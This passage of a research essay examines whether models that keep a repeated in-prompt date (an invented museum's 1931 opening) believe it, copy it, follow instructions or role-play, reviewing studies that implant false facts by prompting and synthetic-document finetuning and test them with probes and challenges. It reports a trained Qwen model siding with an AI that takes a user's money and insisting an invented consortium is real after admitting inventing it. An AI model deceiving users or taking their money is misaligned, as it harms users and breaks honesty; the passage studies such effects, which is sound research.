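| 0.40 | −0.60φ | −0.44φ | −0.33φ |
| 0.65 | −0.35φ | +0.07φ | +0.83φ |
| 1 | 0 | +1φ | +9φ |

When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the last statement determines the answer however many copies come before it. At 0.65, the top of the measured range, two copies are enough to keep the answer at 1931. Small differences in $\lambda$ between models could therefore determine whether repetition matters. In the last row, $\lambda$ has its Bayesian value, but the model still treats every copy as new evidence, so the lead for 1931 grows with each copy.

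The calculation assumes that a model processes the copies one after another as separate messages of equal strength. Kawada and Kellis report that with two messages, a second message that agrees with the first adds less than the first did, and the later message has more influence, as their equation predicts. It is unknown whether this pattern continues to ten messages in one prompt.

Shao and colleagues came closer to measuring how much weight models give to copies. When their prompts stated that the errors of a source's three reports were fully correlated, so that the three were worth only one, Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, gave them a combined weight of 2.9, almost as if they were independent. At the two intermediate correlations, where the correct weights were 1.70 and 1.27, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.002 of them, while GPT-6 Luna's weights were too low, at 0.67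 and 0.78. Some current models therefore count copies as separate evidence even when the prompt states the correlations.

Li and colleagues' experiment could measure this directly if the prompt stated the rate $N$ times before the new tosses. The weight $w_N$ would be the number of observations that $N$ copies of the statement are worth. It should equal $w_1$ if the prompt makes clear that the copies repeat a single report from one source, but rise with $N$ if each statement comes from a source that watched different tosses. The test would need the same control for length as the museum experiment.

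Measuring only the model's current prediction would probably miss the effect of repetition. A model told once that the rate is 75% may already answer 75%. Nine more copies of the statement can't raise that answer, but they could still make it harder to change. The experimenter would also need a question on which later evidence can still move the answer after one statement. On the 100-toss question, Llama-3.1-8B's answer is already fixed once it is told a rate, so $w_N$ couldn't rise measurably. GPT-6 Sol gives one statement a weight of 0.7, which leaves $w_N$ plenty of room to rise.

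Testing several amounts of new evidence would also be useful, because the measured weight of the earlier record depends on the amount. In Qwen3.8-27B's continuations, a record of 64 tosses counted for as much as 15 observations against 8 new tosses, and 27 against 32 new tosses. To match the museum prompt more closely, a test could use rival statements instead of tosses as the contrary evidence and measure weight by the number of rival statements needed to change the answer.

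Reasoning might not solve the problem of repeated statements. It helped in the coin task because the models wrote down the correct quantity to add up. With repeated statements, a model might write that ten reports support 1931 and one supports 1954, even though the ten are copies. If it follows that tally as closely as Qwen3.8-27B followed its own miscounts, reasoning would make the answer harder to change.

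## Belief or copying

A model that still answers 1931 after reading the contradiction may have accepted that date, or it may be copying a year that appears ten times in the prompt without using the meaning of the sentence for anything else. The answer would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to ask for something other than the year, such as whether a child born in 1940 could have attended the opening.

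### What a belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements for a state inside a language model to count as belief-like. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change it and it follows logic across combinations of sentences. It should be uniform, taking the same form for statements about cities as for statements about numbers. And the model should use it to work out what to write.

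Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth in a similar way. They tested whether a model uses a fact in indirectly related tasks, whether it still affirms the fact under scrutiny and challenge, and whether it represents the fact internally similarly to facts it really knows.

Of these criteria, only accuracy can't be tested with the museum prompt, because the museum is invented and has no true opening date. A model that only copies from the prompt can pass a carelessly designed test of any of the others.

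Rewording is the easiest to test. A model that treats 1931 as the opening date should give the same date when asked "When did the museum first admit visitors?", but so would a model that answers "1931" to any question about a date. A better test is to ask the model whether the statement "The museum did not open in 1931" is true. Nearly all its words match the repeated sentence, so a model that responds to familiar wording may answer yes, while one that treats 1931 as the opening date should answer no.

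Inference requires a conclusion that isn't in the prompt, as with the child born in 1940, so the model can't copy the answer word for word. But it could still copy 1931 into its working and subtract correctly without accepting the date as true, much as a reader can work out the age of a character in a novel.

To test action, an experimenter could ask an agent to book a hall for the museum's centenary. The agent should choose 2031, not 2054. Filling in a form with a field for the opening year would be a poor test, because the agent could copy the year from the prompt. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs and their actions changed at different rates, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

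A belief should also withstand a challenge that offers no evidence, such as "Are you sure?", and change in response to good evidence. A model that only copies could easily pass the first part, since the ten sentences stay in the prompt, and could pass the second if the contradiction repeated 1954 often enough. A statement that the museum's only building dates from 1950 is a better test, because it rules out 1931 without supplying another opening date to copy. How far weaker evidence should move the answer depends on the weight of evidence behind that answer.

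The internal test uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model treats a sentence as true. Copying could pass for belief on this test, because ten copies of the museum sentence make it highly probable, and a probe may respond to how probable a sentence is instead of whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar failure. Probes built by Azaria and Mitchell classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth only in the kinds of sentence used to build them.

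Even a representation that passes all these tests might not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* argues that beliefs differ from other representations in their standard of correctness. If the museum opened in 1954, someone who believes that it opened in 1931 is mistaken, but someone who supposes that it did for the sake of a story or a calculation is not.

### Whether the word applies at all

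*Are language models rational?* (2024) also gives the simplest argument that models have beliefs. Models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this on the grounds that models learn to predict tokens from start to finish, so any implicit beliefs they have would be about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model could at most believe that "1931" tends to follow "The museum opened in". Ten copies of the sentence would be good evidence for that belief, because they show what tends to come next in this text. Keeping the answer 1931 after contradicting evidence would then be reasonable as a prediction about tokens, but it would not reflect a belief about the museum.

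Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth, at least in some matters, because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models do this, and they accept that the word "belief" would not be very useful if no internal state met their requirements.

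*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two broader strategies for explaining away the apparent minds of language models. It concludes that neither is decisive, partly because both tend to assume their conclusions. This leaves open whether models have beliefs.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks the more practical question of whether assuming that a model has a belief helps to predict its output. It finds that this works well for highly capable models but not necessarily for early ones, so the comparison of GPT-3 to a library may have been fair in 2020 without applying to later models. A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

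This predictive sense is enough for the museum experiment. If we can use the answer "1931" to predict what the model says about the child and which year it books for the centenary, it is useful to call the answer a belief. If we can predict only further uses of the number 1931, copying is the better description.

### Facts in a prompt and facts learned in training

Slocum and colleagues gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, each with several paragraphs of invented background. Some were plausible news, such as Kansas voters narrowly removing abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they rejected the change). Some were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant, which the researchers call egregious, included gravity following an inverse cube law.

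To set a fact by prompt, the researchers had Claude write 20 system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation, and kept the most convincing one. To train a fact into the model, they trained it further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document finetuning. They also tried editing the weights directly, which worked poorly throughout.

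Both the prompted and the trained models used the false facts in tasks that didn't mention them. Another model classified each response as fitting the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

Such a judge could mistake a mention of a fact for real use of it. One false fact was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. In one published example, the models had to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The prompted model mentioned the false fact as a reason for growing interest and estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million estimated by the model with edited weights, which did not use the fact. The trained model estimated $66 million. These are single responses, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign in the prompted model's figure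 that the fact affected its calculation.

The two methods differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models gave way substantially, while trained models mostly held to the false facts, except the egregious ones. For instance, when asked to criticise the Kansas story, the prompted model replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, while the trained model repeated that it had passed.

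Models sometimes gave way without returning to the truth. In the published debate about Kansas, the prompted model conceded that its story was "problematic" but never said that the amendment had failed. It may have been responding to the pressure more than to the arguments.

One test examined whether longer reasoning would make Qwen3-32B less likely to accept six facts it had been trained on. The researchers prompted it to think in more steps, in more depth or for longer, and also forced it to use a set number of tokens. None of these methods had a consistent effect, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and the model switched between accepting and rejecting a fact partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. The training may have made the facts robust, or the model may never have learned to question what it already accepts. Since the test included no facts supplied in the prompt, it can't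 show whether reasoning would affect those differently from trained ones.

### How the models responded to evidence

Most of these challenges offered little new evidence. Slocum and colleagues tested evidence separately, using a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the true version. The trained model's belief in the false facts it had been trained on then fell substantially, as it should. When the search returned the false version instead, the original model, which had learned the truth in training, also shifted strongly towards the false version. For most types of fact, the two shifts were about equally large.

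A model that changes its answer when shown evidence may therefore be responding to any text that looks authoritative. Detailed accounts had the least effect in a system prompt, more in statements from users, and the most in web search results. If an experimenter put the ten museum sentences in a system prompt and the deed of foundation in a search result, their placement alone could make the model more likely to answer 1954.

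### What the probes found

The internal measurements showed a less sharp distinction between prompting and training. Slocum and colleagues first trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. After either prompting or training, the probe mostly classified the false version of a fact as true and the true version as false, except for egregious facts, so by this measure a prompt alone changed how the model represented the claim.

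A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the model and left 20 others alone. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes detected all the prompted falsehoods and most of the trained-in ones. They missed every trained-in falsehood about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

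The researchers acknowledge that detection by the probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. Their generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on related features. It may therefore have detected how the model encountered a fact rather than whether the model accepted it.

### Repetition and variety in training

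Training also used much more text than prompting. At about 500 tokens each, the 40,000 documents contain 20 million tokens, 20 times what fits in a million-token context window. Trained-in facts typically began to take hold after 1 to 5 million tokens. Prompted facts may be weaker partly because a prompt contains much less text.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how repetitive the training text was. With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of a single description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions that required the model to use the fact elsewhere. In a related test, they trained for the same number of steps on fewer distinct documents. This made little difference for plausible facts, but using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 cut acceptance of one egregious fact from 80% to 50%.

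Prompts may not work the same way, but the result suggests a pattern to look for. Ten identical sentences could be enough to make a model answer 1931 but have little effect on its answer about the centenary. Ten different passages that mention the opening, such as a founder's letter and a newspaper review, might influence both answers more.

One of their prompting tests included some repetition. They compared a description of the false fact alone with the same description followed by 20 example exchanges, eight of which had answers agreeing with the false fact. Adding the examples strengthened the model's acceptance of the false fact, but the best of the 20 prompts written by Claude worked better. The examples looked like the model's own earlier answers, so either repetition or consistency with those answers could explain the gain.

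### A prompted fact that did well

A later experiment ran eight of the same tests on Qwen3-32B and got a different result. It used one invented fact, that in 2027 a research consortium concludes that the most advanced language models count as moral persons. A model trained on 6,903 documents about this scored highly on belief depth, but so did a model that was only given a description of it in the prompt.

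The prompted model even did better on 50 questions about an imagined AI that takes money from its user and defends this as payment for its work. The trained model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, up from almost none before training, but the prompted model sided with it much more often. One possible reason is that the prompted model had the description in its prompt, while the trained model relied on cues in the questions, few of which mentioned 2028 or the type of model in the report.

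Several differences could explain why prompting looked shallow in one study and deep in the other. The most relevant to the museum is that Llama could recall the real result when someone challenged the Kansas story, while Qwen had no record of 2027 to recall. In the Qwen experiment, the judge also compared the invented conclusion with another invented one, in which the consortium decides against moral personhood, rather than with a known truth. The studies also used different models, and the Qwen experiment tested only one fact instead of 24.

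Slocum and colleagues' results don't show which difference matters. Their facts about events after the training cutoff are the closest match, but the original model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false claim that nothing had happened seemed more plausible.

The museum is invented, so a model has no stored date to recall when a user objects. If it keeps answering 1931, it may only be because it has no other date to give. The contradicting passage supplies one, 1954, so the model's response to that passage is more informative than its response to an objection.

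High scores on these tests were also a poor guide to how the model acted. The experimenter had another model question the trained Qwen in seven longer scenarios. In conversations about AI welfare, Qwen argued that the consortium existed, admitted under pressure to inventing it, and then insisted again that it was real. In five of the other scenarios, most of them about workplace decisions, Qwen behaved much like the original model, although these scenarios also involved conflicts between people and AI systems. The fact evidently guided its behaviour mainly where the conversation raised the subject directly.

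### False answers that lead to more false answers

Repeated text can also affect answers to questions it doesn't mention. Two early experiments tested whether false answers in a prompt lead a model to give false answers to new questions. Simple copying is a weaker explanation here, because the wrong answer to the new question usually isn't in the prompt.

The first gave GPT-4 up to 1,024 false sums, such as "1+3=7. 8+2=5.", followed by an unfinished one. With 100 prompts for each number of false sums, the share of wrong answers rose, dipped and rose again as the number grew, but never exceeded 38%. Some wrong answers looked copied, such as 16 for 7+1 after two sums that both ended in 16. Others, such as 13 for 1+6, appeared nowhere in the prompt.

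The second experiment tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on two-option questions, such as whether apples are red or blue. The prompt contained up to ten earlier questions with wrong answers, written as if the model had given them. The experiment's author called the possible result an incorrectness cascade. He or she later found a serious bug and corrected the figures. In the corrected data, with most versions of the prompt, the model made few errors after one or two wrong answers but had an error rate of about 70% after ten.

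The instructions strongly affected the error rate. One version told the model to keep answering correctly if its previous answer was right and incorrectly if it was wrong. Another told it to choose between a character who always answers correctly and one who always answers incorrectly. In both, the error rate passed 90% after four wrong answers and stayed there. When the prompt simply told the model to answer incorrectly, it did so over 95% of the time regardless of the earlier answers. Telling it that it was superintelligent had no detectable effect.

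A model told to be consistent follows that instruction by giving the wrong answer, so the answer shows neither that it believes apples are blue nor that it copied the word. Instruction-following is therefore a third explanation for persistence. A model could take ten identical sentences about the museum as a sign that the user wants it to treat 1931 as given. Fastowski and Kasneci's results fit this explanation for GPT-4o, which gave more correct answers after ten false statements when it was asked for the "true" answer.

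### Newer tests

Earlier errors still affect newer models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the history of a long task and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Increasing model size reduced the effect of the history's length on accuracy, but did not reduce the effect of its errors.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether confidence protects a model from errors in its prompt. Each model tried every problem 50 times, with and without errors in the prompt. If confidence helped, the problems a model usually solved without the errors should also have been the ones it solved with them. With two wrong answers in the prompt, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For the small Gemma 2 9B, the correlation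 fell from 0.30 with two wrong answers to about zero with ten. Confidence seems to have protected some models and not others. But a low correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because it would also appear if the errors had reduced success on every problem to nearly zero.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) has the most useful of these tests for separating belief from copying. Models received an incorrect draft solution and had to judge it before solving the problem. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the model had called the draft wrong. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, new solutions generally still resembled the draft in structure. GPT-OSS-20B also solved far fewer problems than it did without a draft, while some Nemotron models recovered and even did better. A model that rejects a draft and still follows its structure isn't showing belief in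 the draft. By analogy, a model could correctly call the museum sentence a misprint and still answer 1931.

Most of these tests describe past events that the model can't check. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence on earlier errors comes from inserted histories with no environment behind them, so it can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of the environment's actual state. An agent that saved a wrong date to a file has a reason to take that mistake into account, because the file would still contain the wrong date even if the mistake were removed from the history.

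### Role-play

A model could also answer 1931 because it is role-playing a scenario in which the museum opened that year. Unlike following an instruction, this doesn't require anyone to ask for it. Ten insistent sentences might be enough to make the prompt look like the opening of a story.

Slocum and colleagues tested role-play by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. It also used the false fact much less than a model trained on it did when a wrong answer would cause real harm, at least for technical errors and plausible news. Models given false facts in a prompt without being told to pretend also scored well on direct questions and poorly under scrutiny, so they may have been pretending too.

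A model can be trained to pretend that something is true without coming to accept it. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, and it stopped giving the false answers when they removed that prompt. They suspect that it had learned to play a role and that its ordinary answers were unaffected. In contrast, training on the documents still implanted all but the egregious facts, even when the documents carried a notice that they were false.

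Probes don't easily distinguish role-play from belief. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed prewritten conversations to a model, including one in which its character comes to describe itself as a god. The model's internal representation of general facts stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's subject, true answers registered as false and false ones as true. A probe that classifies "The museum opened in 1931" as true after ten copies could be detecting the same kind of change.

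### Telling the explanations apart

A few changes to the museum prompt would help separate the four explanations. The table gives the expected effect of each change on how often a model that had answered 1931 keeps that answer.

| Change to the prompt | Belief | Copying | Instruction-following | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten sentences are about a different museum | Falls | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
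| The question asks which date is most likely to be true | Little change | Little change | Falls | May fall |
| A wrong date would cause harm | Little change | Little change | May fall | Falls |
| The contradiction proves that the building dates from 1950 | Falls | Little change | Little change | May fall |

Changing the ten sentences to be about a different museum keeps the year and most of the wording but makes them irrelevant to the question. If the model still answers 1931 for the Tarnmouth museum, the number itself is affecting the answer. In this test, the contradiction should not give another date, because the model could switch to that one.

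A model's behaviour may have more than one cause. In Fastowski and Kasneci's experiment, asking for the true answer recovered less than half of GPT-4o's lost accuracy. Instruction-following could explain the recovered part. The rest could come from copying, belief, or continued pretence if the instruction was too weak to stop it. The same change of wording barely helped LLaMA-2-13B, so a test that identifies the cause in one model may not identify it in another.
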